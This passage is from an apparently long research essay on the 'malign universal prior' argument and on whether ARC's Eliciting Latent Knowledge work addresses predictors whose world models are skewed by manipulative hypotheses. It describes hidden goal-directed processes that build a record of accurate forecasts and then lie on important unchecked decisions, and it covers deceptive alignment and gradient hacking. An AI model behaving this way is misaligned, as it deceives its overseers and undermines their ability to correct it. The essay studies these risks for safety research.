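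In Christiano's argument, that other process is a simulated civilisation. He guesses that Turing machines (simple abstract computers) with two to four internal states could probably run worlds rich enough for life. For the Game of Life, Xu's estimate comes to about 16 bytes: up to 6 for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern from which intelligence might evolve, and 2 for an instruction specifying which cell to read and how often. The agents aren't specified in those bytes but appear as the program runs, and given enough time they may control most of their world.

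Agents who understood their own physics could tell that it was simple enough to have weight in someone's universal prior. If a program in that prior simulates their world and outputs part of it, that part becomes a forecast in another world, so the agents could look for the simplest places to read and take control of them. Xu illustrates this with people as the agents. The prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could choose its output by moving iron. That program is too long to have much weight, and agents in the Game of Life would do better to control the cells that were alive at the start.

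These agents stand to gain influence over decisions in other universes, and through those decisions, over resources. Xu gives the example of a decision about which program to write and run next, since agents who could sway it might get themselves written into existence. The attempt need not take many of their resources either. Christiano points out that a civilisation can choose to make it with a probability of only 1%, which reduces the weight of the resulting hypothesis by just 7 bits.

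First the agents need a record of accurate predictions. They simulate worlds in which somebody relies on the prior and send out the observations that such a person would receive, ignoring everyone else. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the agents' own world, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth influencing. Concentrating on those decisions gains the agents a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits. Christiano calls this advantage the anthropic update. The program that simulates physics and searches for the camera doesn't get this advantage, since it has to distinguish the camera from everything else in the universe.

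When a decision the agents care about arrives, they make a false prediction. Christiano suspects that some of them would keep forecasting accurately forever, but he expects most to have an agenda and eventually give up some of their weight to advance it.

### Why a small total loss is not enough

A standard theorem about mixtures of hypotheses seems to rule this out. It measures each forecast by its *log loss*, which is log₂(1/p) bits when the predictor gave probability p to what then happened. A forecast of 50% for something that happens costs one bit, and a forecast of 100% costs nothing. Added up over a whole sequence x, the losses come to log₂(1/P(x)). Now take any hypothesis h that starts with weight w. The predictor's P(x) is a sum that contains w × h(x), and none of the other terms is negative, so

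P(x) ≥ w × h(x)

and therefore

total loss of the predictor ≤ total loss of h + log₂(1/w)

The predictor's total loss never exceeds h's by more than log₂(1/w) bits, however long the sequence runs. If h is the true account of the world and its prior weight w is one in a million, the excess is at most 20 bits, or an average of at most 0.00002 bits per forecast over a million forecasts.

A manipulative hypothesis can corrupt an important forecast without exceeding this limit. Each time the predictor gives 1% to an observation that h gave 99%, it loses about 6.6 bits more than h does. A limit of twenty bits allows three such mistakes, and the theorem does not restrict when they happen, so one of them could be the forecast on which the diamond depends. For a realistic h the limit is much looser. Xu guesses that it takes at least a megabyte to single out an important decision that somebody makes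 using the universal prior. If h were a megabyte long, or eight million bits, the theorem would allow over a million mistakes of this size. The predictor might make far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

Log loss also doesn't account for how much a forecast matters. A wrong forecast about tomorrow's cloud cover adds as many bits of loss as an equally wrong forecast about whether a plan will kill its operators. Observers can reduce the weight of a hypothesis that has misled them, as in the earlier 32-to-1 example, but this helps little if the mistake was irreversible.

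A hypothesis is not penalized for false forecasts that nobody checks. A predictor that serves a planner forecasts the results of many plans, but the owners carry out only one. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis makes every safe plan look dangerous. The owners never try those plans, so they never check the false forecasts. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* likewise argues that a hypothesis with goals can delay its false forecasts indefinitely or confine them to situations that are unlikely to arise.

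The theorem also assumes that some program in the mixture describes the world correctly. This assumption fails if people act on the predictor's forecasts, because the world then depends on the predictor, which no program can compute. One reviewer of Xu's restatement concluded that the danger exists only in such worlds, and that a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict would remove it. But agents who can recognise an important decision that will bring no feedback could mislead the predictor only on that decision, even in a computable world.

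### Is the manipulators' program really the shorter one?

Xu argues that a program can forecast correctly N times and then start to lie without containing extra instructions for the switch. The program contains the laws of a simple world, and the agents who evolve there work out for themselves when to deviate. The switch therefore adds nothing to the program's length, which should be compared with the length of a program that keeps forecasting correctly by simulating physics and finding the camera.

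Steiner tried to settle this comparison with rough arithmetic. A person who takes in 10⁷ bits a second for 80 years accumulates about 10¹⁶ bits of observations to explain. Earth contains about 10⁵¹ electrons, so a program that listed the state of each one would be far longer than the observations. A competitive physical hypothesis therefore has to start from simple laws and a simple initial state, then use extra bits to locate the observer. Steiner was surprised to find that the calculation favoured the manipulators, and concluded that the prior is malign but that this is not a big deal.

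Wyeth had been sceptical for a different reason. If the universal prior gives substantial weight to the hypothesis that its user is in a simulation, then perhaps the user should too, in which case there has been no attack. Wyeth calls the user's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. Each hypothesis has to specify laws of physics, starting conditions, and a pointer to the place where the observations come from. If the laws and starting conditions are about equally complex in both, the hypotheses' relative weight depends on the pointers. Wyeth used to think that Adversaria could at best match Predictoria's weight, since its pointer also has to pick out the right planet.

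Other researchers at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University persuaded Wyeth that the draw was not so clear. People know that anything making forecasts about the universe is a physical thing inside it, but the universal prior does not include this assumption. Under that prior, a stream of observations could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, and it takes extra bits to specify that the sensor belongs to a robot or a brain. Adversaria would simulate only places where somebody makes decisions, so a hypothesis that runs through Adversaria does not need to specify most of those bits. Wyeth compares this to the reasoning of someone who finds it unlikely that they should be a thinking being and not a rock, infers a creator who is also a thinking being, and decides to obey Him. Wyeth had expected simplicity to rule out such an argument under the universal prior,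 but now believes the argument would have more weight under that prior than people should give it.

Wyeth still sees many obstacles to such manipulation. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late time takes more bits. That life must care a lot about other universes, have spare computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rival manipulators. The user's universe must be computable, and preferably simple, yet the user must be able to reason about Adversaria.

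Adversaria can also threaten to intervene only so often. The hypothesis stays short only if the moment of intervention is easy to specify, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. As these moments pass without incident, the predictor should learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind, though Wyeth thinks the threat could last for many years and be worst around important decisions. Wei Dai, in a reply Wyeth quotes, thinks the manipulators could preserve the simulations' combined weight by stopping each simulation after intervening in it and starting a new one from the latest untouched state of the user's world.

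Wyeth sees no obvious flaw in the argument's logic but thinks the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. Wyeth is also unsure whether the question matters for AI safety at all.

### Could the agents know enough to interfere?

The inhabitants of a program cannot see which part of their world it outputs as its prediction. The same physics is compatible with any rule for choosing that part, and nothing they observe favours one rule over another. One critic infers that they could not target a manipulation even if they wanted to, and that their best policy would be to carry on as normal, since they would lose their influence as soon as the program made a wrong forecast.

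Christiano answers that the agents don't need to know the rule. They could send the same message in many ways at once, for example through giant structures or by controlling the most energetic events in their universe, and ignore the rules that nobody could control. Rules that read one particular camera on one planet make up an extremely small share of all possible rules, and the agents only have to control a larger share. He supposes, purely for illustration, that a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all rules read a given camera and 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the most energetic events. Agents who controlled those events would then start with an advantage of 400 bits.

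The agents must also predict what users of the prior will do, and nostalgebraist doubts that they can. No program can compute the universal prior, so the agents, who live inside programs, can't compute it or simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate someone who uses a practical substitute, but people choose practical methods partly for speed, and a fast method would give little weight to a program that has to run whole galaxies before it prints anything. The agents' influence is therefore largely limited to the universal prior, whose users they can't simulate. Also, if the method they simulate runs their own program, the simulation contains a slower copy of them. By the time the copy reaches the moment when somebody reads its output, the real moment has long passed.

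A commenter replied that people often manipulate processes they could not reproduce. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what makes officials trust one adviser over another, and exploit it, without being able to simulate the government. On this view, the agents only need to forecast more efficiently than the process that is weighing them, and large differences in efficiency between algorithms are common. The commenter also treats the agents' computing limits as a detail to correct for later, as theorists often do. Neither side has proved its case, but nostalgebraist thinks these limits are the problem. The agents' approximation contains programs that contain a cruder approximation, and so on, and small errors in a system that refers to itself can change its behaviour completely.

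Two further objections have clearer answers. The first is that manipulators with opposing aims might cancel out. But weight falls so steeply with program length that one simple universe may dominate any particular version of the prior. If a hundred universes did have equal weight, Xu suggests that the manipulators in each could act with a probability of 1%, so that usually no more than one group would act at a time. The second objection is that simulating so many users might take too much computation. Xu grants that this is possible, but notes that the computation needed is relatively fixed while the number of users is large, and that some universes would have much more computing power than others.

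### Which steps need unlimited computation

No real predictor weighs every program. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that Christiano's reasoning depends little on the universal prior and that a more general argument can replace it. Separating the steps of that reasoning shows how much of it could apply to a predictor that someone could build.

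| Step | Does it need idealised computation? |
|---|---|
| Every program counts, however slowly it runs | Yes |
| Civilisations evolve inside a hypothesis and simulate the predictor's users | Yes, or something close to it |
| The predictor's total loss exceeds that of a hypothesis by at most log₂(1/w) | No, but the forecasts must really be a weighted average of hypotheses |
| A process that reasons well forecasts better than the method that found it | No |
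| A forecast earns the same score whatever the motive behind it | No |
| A predictor reasons about simulators without running a simulation | No |

A commenter on Wyeth's post proposes a method between the ideal and a real network, which gives equal weight to every program up to some maximum length and stops any that runs too long. This method is computable, and the loss theorem still holds for programs that stay within the limits. But another commenter points out that simulating our universe takes so much computation that a limit on running time would usually exclude the true physical account from the hypotheses. To succeed, the search would then have to find programs that are efficient learners, with their own priors and possibly goals.

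The choice of programming language can give a manipulative hypothesis a higher prior probability than it deserves. The usual reply is that different versions of the universal prior converge as data accumulate. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this reply is in tension with using computable approximations, because these do not always converge. With a computable approximation, the hypothesis's advantage might therefore persist.

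Manipulative hypotheses could arise by three routes: civilisations simulated inside a universal prior, goal-directed processes produced by training, and a predictor's own conclusion that it is in a simulation. The first route depends on two steps that need idealised computation, and a network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each forecast cannot simulate a universe.

### Goal-directed processes that training could produce

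Christiano later adapted the argument to neural networks, in a version that does not involve other universes. A training method's inductive bias acts as a prior, and he thinks the one built into neural networks is poor. A thoughtful agent could do better before observing anything, for instance by considering only hypotheses that explain why it exists and on which its choices make a difference, which excludes the overwhelming majority of programs. Training might happen to produce a *learned optimizer*, a trained model whose own computation includes search, learning or planning. If the optimizer's prior is better than the network's, it will forecast better from the same data, and training will reinforce it.

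A learned optimizer might forecast well because accuracy is its only goal, or because it has some quite different goal and good forecasts help it gain or keep influence. The training score cannot be used to tell these cases apart. Christiano worries that, because some goals are easier to specify than others, the simplest process that forecasts well may have a goal unrelated to forecasting. Such a process could do something catastrophic once nobody was able to check its forecasts. He calls this a huge obstacle in theory and thinks there is a reasonable chance that it will cause trouble in practice, although he finds it unclear how serious the trouble would be.

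This version uses only two of the steps in the table: that a process which reasons well can beat the method that found it, and that the score does not depend on motives. It replaces the others with assumptions about training. Training must produce a learned optimizer whose goal extends beyond the current forecast. The optimizer must also understand its situation well enough to recognise a forecast that matters and that nobody will check.

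Calculations about the universal prior don't help much in judging how likely this is, because gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters instead of reweighting a list of hypotheses. It may rewrite a goal-directed process before that process can protect itself. It may also remove any part of the computation that checks for a chance to deviate, since the same capacity could be used to improve forecasts. But once a learned optimizer forecasts as well as it can to serve its own goals, gradient descent has no forecasting error left to correct.

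Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, study large language models as predictors of the world. They regard prediction as the easiest objective they know of to instil in a model, because it is simple, and they think there is a decent chance that a model trained to predict will in fact be a predictor. But they also list a deceptive agent trying to gain power among the things a language model might be internally. The unfinished draft *how likely are malign priors over objectives* surveys five documents on the question and finds their arguments that training favours malign goals inconclusive. It suggests that some general mechanism may make the usual combination of pre-training and fine-tuning controllable.

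If the outer training process made the best possible use of its computing power, no process inside it could forecast better, so a manipulative one would not improve the predictor. Real training methods are much less efficient than that, but in the discussion of Xu's restatement, one defender of the malign-prior argument agreed that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. A developer whose predictor is much less intelligent than something running inside it is wasting resources, and has reason to fix that whether or not the inner process is malign. The remedy is harder to find because deleting the inner process would make the predictor worse.

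### A predictor that concludes it is in a simulation

A predictor might also reach a distorted view of the world by reasoning about where its data come from, which Hubinger and colleagues call *anthropic capture*. Suppose the predictor thinks a future AI is probably running many simulations of it to influence its forecasts. It should then expect the AI to interfere at some point, and its best forecast might be that the world will suddenly change in whatever way the AI has chosen. A real AI could influence the predictor by running such simulations, or just by being the kind of system the predictor expects to run them. This could happen even if no agents evolve inside the predictor and its training gave it no goal beyond accuracy.

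One participant in the debate expects this problem in most realistic AI designs, not just those built on the universal prior. An AI cannot simulate an environment more complex than itself, so it has to reason about that environment abstractly, and it can then consider who would have a motive to simulate it. Its guess must still be specific enough to exploit, because a predictor that suspects a simulation but has no idea what the simulators want will not shift its forecasts in any particular direction.

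The belief can be strong from the start, or unusual questions can bring it on. People often use a predictor by *conditioning* it: they give it an observation and ask what would follow. If the observation is very unlikely in the ordinary world, a simulation becomes a better explanation for it. For example, suppose the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to being in a simulation whose operators can stage any event and would stage this one. A user asks what would follow an event that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring naturally. The odds in favour of the simulation are then

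(1/10,000 × 1) ÷ (1/1,000,000) = 100 to 1

and nearly the whole forecast describes what the operators would do next. The predictor's initial probability of being in a simulation therefore limits how unlikely an observation its users can safely ask about. They can't remove the limit by adding further observations, Hubinger and colleagues point out, because anything they add could happen in a simulation too.

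The same arithmetic applies to a different danger, in which the predictor has no false belief about where its data come from. Someone might ask a language model to continue a document, dated a year from now, that contains a complete solution to AI alignment. People are unlikely to find one so soon, so the model may infer that a deceptive AI wrote the document to manipulate its readers, and continue it as such an AI would. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to guessing who played an exceptionally strong game of chess. The players were probably human if the game took place in 1990, but almost certainly machines if it took place in 2022. A predictor that reasons this way may be right about the imagined world. Its output is still dangerous to read, but its world model is not malign in the sense of having been distorted by manipulative hypotheses.

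According to Hubinger and colleagues, whether a trained network is vulnerable to anthropic capture depends on how it models its "cameras". A language model's camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. A network might have learned to predict one specific physical process. A simulated camera would be a different process, so its output would be irrelevant to the network's predictions. Or the network might allow for any process that could have produced its data, as the universal prior does, and only then is it vulnerable. Keeping track of the possibility of a simulation doesn't improve performance in training, so a network might never devote any capacity to it. But if training produces a general method of searching for explanations, that search will also find the simulation hypothesis, even though no training example rewarded it.

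## Which of the two failures did the Alignment Research Center set out to solve?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out to solve the first failure, the dishonest reporter. Its researchers count an answer as a failure only if the model knows that another answer is better, and a predictor with a malign world model may not know that. They don't explicitly exclude such predictors, but the exclusion follows from how they define success and from the kind of predictor they chose to study first. It is in slight tension with their broader stated ambition for the problem.

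### What a solution must achieve

Christiano and colleagues measure every proposal against what they call the unaligned benchmark, the model that developers would get from some architecture, loss and optimisation algorithm if they took no special steps to elicit its knowledge. The loss might score forecasts of video, but it could also score image labels or actions in an environment. The builder must supply a version of this model that produces the same outputs and can then answer a question in ordinary language, along with a way of training it that takes a similar amount of computation. The result is a solution if it meets three conditions:

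- It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
- When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same as the benchmark's.
- When somebody does ask a question, it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

None of these conditions requires the model's beliefs to be true. A manipulative hypothesis that forecasts well in training doesn't raise the loss, so a model that contains one can meet the second condition. If the benchmark would have contained the same hypothesis, the solution may inherit it.

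The second condition also discourages builders from changing the predictor. In the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a reply on ARC's behalf explains that the predictor should normally train exactly as the benchmark does. The reporter is an addition that might take 10% as many resources to train, so doubling that amount adds little to the total. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts could stop it from using concepts that make its reasoning far more efficient. These limits suit the first failure, because developers can fix a dishonest reporter without changing the predictor, whereas a malign world model is inside the predictor, which ARC wanted to leave alone.

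### Seven tests for knowledge

The third condition depends on the word "knows", which Christiano and colleagues do not formally define. They don't expect a formal definition until somebody solves the problem, so for now they rely on human judgement, guided by seven informal tests. If a model gives a wrong answer and the case clearly passes all seven, they take it as compelling evidence that the model knew better. The tests are not necessary conditions for knowledge, and a builder may still argue that a model that passes them all didn't really know.

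The table applies the tests to cases A and B from the earlier theft example. This time the owner asks whether anybody has tampered with the camera, and the reporter says no.

| Test | Case A: sound predictor, human simulator | Case B: manipulated predictor, direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the outside world, both here and in the training examples | Passes | Passes |
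| The right and wrong answers are very different | Passes | Passes |
| Tampering has observable effects that people roughly understand | Passes | Passes |
| The AI understands how people use the relevant words | Passes | Passes |
| The best forecast depends on whether there is tampering | Passes | Passes |
| Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks tampering, and this lowers the loss | Passes | Can pass |
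| On this particular input, the same feature makes the forecast score better than it would if the wrong answer were true | Passes | Fails |

Case B can pass the sixth test because a manipulative hypothesis has to track tampering well most of the time to build a good record. Only the seventh test separates the two cases. In case A, the predictor correctly forecast a safe-looking diamond because it had inferred that the thief would rig the camera. If the thief had taken the diamond and left the camera alone, the screen would have shown an empty pedestal and the forecast would have scored badly.

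In case B, the predictor made the same forecast and got the same score, but 97% of its weight was on a hypothesis under which the diamond was very probably safe. Almost none of its success came from detecting the tampering. The reporter's "no" is false, but it isn't a failure of ELK because it matches the predictor's own false belief.

The result changes if the manipulative process itself tracks the truth. Suppose it represents the rigged camera and uses that information to predict the footage correctly, but still makes the predictor's overall belief "no tampering". This case passes all the tests if they are read literally, because they concern the model's whole computation and not just the part that holds its overall belief. A wrong answer would then count as a failure of ELK. So the tests exclude manipulated predictors only when the truth plays no part in producing the forecast.

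### The assumption of an accurate predictor

Christiano and colleagues also want the reporter to be a direct translator when its predictor is mistaken, for example when a human operator's trick fools even the AI. They accept that training will penalise the reporter for the wrong answer, and hope only that it will avoid unnecessary penalties.

The Alignment Research Center also assumes a broadly accurate predictor when it describes direct translation. It describes two steps, first from the predictor's Bayes net to reality, then from reality to the human's Bayes net, and assumes that each net predicts well because it corresponds to reality in some way. A manipulative hypothesis can instead predict well in order to gain weight, and where it departs from reality, the first step fails because nothing real corresponds to that part of the net. An honest reporter could still state what the predictor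 believes, but the two steps would no longer describe what it is doing.

ARC is more explicit in its prize rules. *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that ARC is interested in features of reality that are "accurately reflected in the predictor's Bayes net" but missing from the human's. Its list of difficult situations includes plans for which the predictor correctly anticipates tampering but people see nothing suspicious. When ARC announced the winners, it described the direct translator as "faithfully conveying what happened", which is true only if the predictor's beliefs about what happened are correct.

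### Narrow questions

ARC also limits which questions the model has to answer. Under *narrow elicitation*, people ask only about things they already understand, and only in situations where the answer would be clear to anyone who knew the facts. The events behind the answer can be arbitrarily strange. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the 2021 report with two others, gave an example in the discussion of ARC's announcement. A robber might use technology that nobody could explain to the diamond's owners, but the owners would still understand that the diamond was gone.

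Christiano and colleagues mainly want to know why the camera shows what it does. If it shows a healthy person going about their day, the usual explanation is that a healthy person is there. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, an automaton, or a real person whose neurons are controlled by tiny computers. The model doesn't have to describe the trick. It can even answer that the footage looks normal by chance, as long as it doesn't give the usual explanation when that explanation is false.

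In one of the Alignment Research Center's examples, somebody secretly replaces a chair with an identical one at 7:05. At 7:06 the AI must not explain the chair's unchanged appearance by saying that nothing has happened to it. In another example, an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its users blame "miasma", or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party in a way that people would normally blame on miasma, the AI should say that miasma was present. If somebody poisoned all ten, it should not say this, even though the users might still blame miasma. In both examples, the AI understands the situation at least as well as the people do, and the difficulty is expressing its better understanding in their terms.

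The SmartVault questions are about objects outside the AI. Christiano and colleagues see it as an advantage that these questions are not about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". A question about whether some component of the predictor is skewing its forecasts would therefore be different from the ones they set out to answer.

The Alignment Research Center still thinks narrow elicitation may be enough to use powerful AI safely. Under its proposal, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. Each person judges only whether they will be fed, unharmed and able to think over the next 24 hours. They then delegate later decisions to the version of themselves who is in the best condition at the end of that day, or to someone else they trust more. That person delegates in turn, and after many steps the chain reaches people wise enough to judge the far future. Meanwhile,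 the AI has to keep people safe and gather resources that they can use once they know what they want.

Nobody can question people who don't exist yet, so the AI has to predict what each would say. Christiano and colleagues hope for good results if the AI is as capable as its unaligned competitors, reasons competently about people, and answers honestly about the futures it predicts. But a manipulative hypothesis could skew the predictions about a few important delegates, and an honest reporter would pass on the skewed predictions. The argument that narrow questions are enough therefore depends on a sound predictor as well as an honest reporter.

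### The difficulty ARC postponed

Christiano and colleagues tentatively divide the difficulties of ELK into ontology identification, which concerns predictors that reason by straightforward inference, and *learned optimization*, which concerns predictors that are themselves learned optimizers. A learned optimizer might train smaller models of its own, use goal-directed rules of thumb, or contain competing processes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is nearly all about ontology identification and covers learned optimization in one appendix.

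The Alignment Research Center focused on ontology identification first because it thought any method for learned optimizers would probably build on a method for simpler predictors. It treated ontology identification as the base case and put the rest "on the backburner". It wrote that the base case might be 50% of the remaining difficulty, or 5%.

The appendix's two main examples are about where a predictor's latent knowledge may be located. They don't address manipulative hypotheses, though any produced by training would be learned optimizers and so might seem to belong there. In the first example, a predictor infers which objects are in a scene and then trains a small model to simulate them quickly. The small model may contain knowledge that never reaches the outer reporter, which would have to solve a miniature version of ELK to extract it. The outer reporter could instead learn to train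 an inner reporter that answers as a person would, which would recreate the human simulator one level down. In the second example, a predictor chooses which calculations to run on a kind of scratchpad. Both the model that makes these choices and the calculations themselves may contain latent knowledge.

Both examples are still cases of the first failure, because some part of the predictor contains the answer and the reporter doesn't report it, though the knowledge is harder to find. Neither example has an inner process that distorts the predictor's beliefs to serve a goal. Christiano and colleagues come closer to describing such a process when they worry about a model that reasons about how to lower its loss. That model might recognise an input that could never appear in training, and its answers might then be badly wrong.

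ARC sketches three ideas for dealing with learned optimizers but is pessimistic about handling these optimizers in practice without more research. It leaves a further problem to "future people (and AI)": a learned optimizer might design a new kind of AI and use it as a calculating aid, and somebody would then have to align that system too. ARC wants to leave later researchers in a good position to do this, with AI systems that are motivated to help.

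In the prize rules, ARC advised entrants not to worry about an original predictor that had learned some optimization beyond ordinary inference. But they did have to worry if their own training scheme might encourage optimization that wasn't already there.

Even with learned optimization set aside, a world model could still be malign. A predictor with no optimizer inside it could conclude by ordinary inference that it is probably in a simulation. That predictor would belong to the base case, and a reporter that accurately conveyed its forecasts about the diamond would satisfy ARC's criterion, even if belief in the simulation hypothesis had made those forecasts false.

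### The wider ambition

Other passages in *Eliciting latent knowledge* sound much broader. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that makes an AI report what it knows "no matter how SGD [stochastic gradient descent] shapes its mind internally". Taken at face value, this covers all learned optimizers, including malign ones.

They also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two difficulties, which they call genres of counterexamples. They are sceptical of research that assumes one is solved and works on the other, because both lines of research may miss the real problem. They considered the name "narrow ontology identification" for their work but rejected it, partly because they could not say precisely where ontology identification ends and learned optimization begins. They acknowledge that solving the broader problem probably requires solving many other difficulties as well.

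Christiano came to the subject by first considering what he saw as the more ominous case, in which gradient descent produces a competent consequentialist, an agent that is good at choosing actions for their results. One possible response was to learn what such an agent knows without training the agent itself, and give that knowledge to people. But the agent might care about something that is simple in its own model, such as its observations. People who had the model might still be unable to tell whether the agent's plans were dangerous, because nothing in it would match their own concepts. This made ontology identification the most obvious obstacle.

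Christiano and colleagues also expected work on ELK to help with *deceptive alignment*, in which an agent behaves well in training and seeks power once deployed. In both problems, an honest policy and a bad one have the same loss, so developers need a penalty that favours the honest one. The group therefore had hidden agents in mind and hoped to return to them with better tools.

This ambition widens the range of predictors that a solution must handle, but the aim is still to report what the model knows. The problem includes cases where an agent inside the predictor knows about the theft and hides it, but not cases where the agent has convinced the predictor of a falsehood, unless the predictor still partly relies on the truth to make its forecast.

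### Manipulation of people

An appendix to *Eliciting latent knowledge* is about avoiding "subtle manipulation" of people, which is a different problem from the second failure, though the two might seem the same. In its main example, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement for somebody to watch. Five years later, that person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. They can review their own reasoning and find nothing wrong with it.

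Narrow questions would not expose the marketer whose short advertisement changes a person's values years later. People have no model of how that could happen, so the AI may describe the change as chance. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many possible worlds instead. The person could have seen many other advertisements, and after nearly all of them would have thought a future full of paperclips was bad. The version of the person who disagrees is therefore suspect, even if nobody understands how the advertisement worked.

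They also note that this could go wrong if people slowly go mad in any atmosphere but their own. Most possible atmospheres would then lead to madness, and a simple comparison would treat sanity as the oddity. They propose giving more weight to conditions like those people have always lived in. In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's announcement, Wei Dai asked whether the method would also screen out a friend's good arguments. The reply was that it would screen out anything that significantly changed a person's values, unless the person specifically wanted it.

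To protect people, the appendix relies on the predictor for all these comparisons. The predictor has to forecast what the person would think after each advertisement and, ideally, what else the marketer might have tried. Christiano and colleagues hope it will be as sophisticated as the attacker. A manipulative hypothesis could defeat the method by making it look as though most versions of the person would come to love paperclips, and the appendix offers no way to protect the predictor from this.

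### What ARC's researchers have said about malign priors

*Eliciting latent knowledge* does not discuss the universal prior or Solomonoff induction. Two of its three authors, Christiano and Mark Xu, had already written about the malign-prior argument, so they can hardly have overlooked the subject. It seems more likely that they saw it as a separate problem or as part of the work they were postponing, but they don't say which.

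The Alignment Research Center came closest to announcing an exclusion when it listed topics it was not working on, including the complexity of human values, decision theory, and the incentives of powerful optimizers. It expected some of these to come up again on the way to solving ELK. The list plausibly covers manipulative hypotheses, since they are a problem about an optimizer's incentives, though the Center does not name them.

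Some informal remarks from the Alignment Research Center suggest that it wanted true answers as well as honest ones. In the discussion of its announcement, Xu said that the AI should in some sense answer like a person who "knew what was really going on". Xu warned that the phrase might mislead, and explained that it meant the answer the person would give if the sensors were working as intended. No reporter can provide that answer if the predictor has the wrong one. Since the formal criterion requires only that the model not know better, Xu's phrase is best read as applying to cases where the predictor is right.

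ARC came closer to the malign-prior worry in the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*. A reader asked whether unlimited computation would solve ELK, since AI assistants could then help people understand everything. The reply discussed HCH, an idealised arrangement in which a person answers questions by consulting many further copies of the same arrangement. The writer thought that "internal consequentialists" would probably overtake HCH even if it worked well, and was not sure how to prevent this. This resembles the malign-prior worry because processes with their own goals take over a larger reasoning process, but here that larger process is the method for helping people understand the world, not the predictor.

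The most direct statement about false beliefs is in the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) announcement. A reader described a model that treats a world with rigged sensors as the same state as a good world, and pointed out that such a model has no latent knowledge of the difference. Someone from ARC agreed that some models would mistakenly expect good results from actions that really lead to tampering, but did not think this was "a big problem". They argued that a planner using such a model looks for ways to produce good results, and the details that make tampering succeed are different from the ones that produce good results, so the planner shouldn't end up with a plan that fools the sensors. They added that they might be missing something.

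This is a good answer for honest mistakes. If a predictor wrongly forecasts that a plan will protect the diamond, the plan would also have to fool the camera by luck. With a manipulative hypothesis, luck isn't needed, because the process behind it could work out which actions would fool the camera and then forecast that they would keep the diamond safe. The planner sees only the forecasts, so it would choose a plan that the process had already designed to fool the camera.

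## Would an honest reporter reveal that the world model has been manipulated?

An honest reporter reveals manipulation only if some part of the system still represents the truth and the reporter is meant to report what that part represents. The direct translator that Christiano and colleagues describe reports only the predictor's overall belief. A manipulative hypothesis may have skewed that belief while a process inside the hypothesis represents the diamond's exact location. Alternatively, the predictor may believe that its camera feed comes from a simulation, or it may be wrong, with no part that represents the truth more accurately.

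### Christiano's reason for optimism

Paul Christiano has given a general reason to think that honest answers could expose even very strange misbehaviour. He looks for alignment methods that work in any situation he can imagine, but he expects those methods to be mundane. A model needs strange abilities to fail in strange ways, and he wants a method that puts whatever abilities a model has to good use. An unusual countermeasure would then become available at the same time as the model became capable of the unusual failure.

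One of Christiano's examples is *gradient hacking*, in which a model interferes with its own training. Suppose gradient descent is about to pass through a parameter setting θ on its way to a much better-aligned setting θ*. The model could prevent this by behaving badly whenever its parameters are θ. The ordinary loss depends only on behaviour, so it would be high at θ, and gradient descent would move away. Christiano assumes that the developers also have a question-answerer that reflects everything the model knows, and that they ask it what the loss should be at θ. To sabotage its training, the model must know about its own parameters and how the loss depends on them, so the question-answerer can use that knowledge to answer that the loss should be low at θ because θ leads to θ*.

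In his other example, people have no microscopes, but an AI has an accurate model of the microscopic world. The AI might build up influence there for generations before people noticed any effect. To plan this, it would have to predict events generations ahead. A question-answerer that generalised equally well could tell people now how the plan would end.

Christiano strongly suspects that the eventual algorithm will look quite different from the one in the gradient-hacking example. But in both examples the dangerous knowledge is inside the model, so the argument should be strongest against a process inside the predictor that knows about a theft and conceals it.

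### A subprocess that knows about the theft

In case B of the earlier theft example, the direct translator answered 4%, the weighted average of a 99% forecast from a sound hypothesis and a 1% forecast from a manipulative one. If a goal-directed process inside the manipulative hypothesis has worked out that the theft will happen and outputs 1% to hide it, the direct translator still answers 4%, because the process's private estimate is not one of the forecasts it averages.

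Whether the system really believes 4% depends on how one ascribes beliefs to a computation. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano allows several methods without trying to settle on a correct one. One is to put questions to the computation in some code and treat its outputs as answers. Another is to assume that it is pursuing a goal and ask what it would have to believe for its behaviour to make sense. For example, someone who watches a chess program and assumes that it wants to win can infer that it expects a certain line of play to favour Black. A third is to look at how its behaviour depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 if that number were not prime, then in a sense it knows that the number is prime. Christiano also allows people to ascribe beliefs to any part of a computation.

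These methods give different answers for the manipulative hypothesis. Its output suggests that it puts the probability of a theft at 1%, but its behaviour makes sense only if a process inside it expects a theft, since otherwise it would have nothing to hide.

Christiano deals with such disagreements by demanding more of the question-answerer. He calls it *ascription universal* if, for any computation, it is better informed than every set of beliefs that people could reasonably ascribe to that computation. The question-answerer may use more resources when the computation is more complex, though ideally only slightly more than the computation itself uses. He defines "better informed" from the point of view of somebody who is deciding whom to trust. The question-answerer A is better informed than a computation C if

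E[X | Φ] = E[A's estimate of X | Φ]

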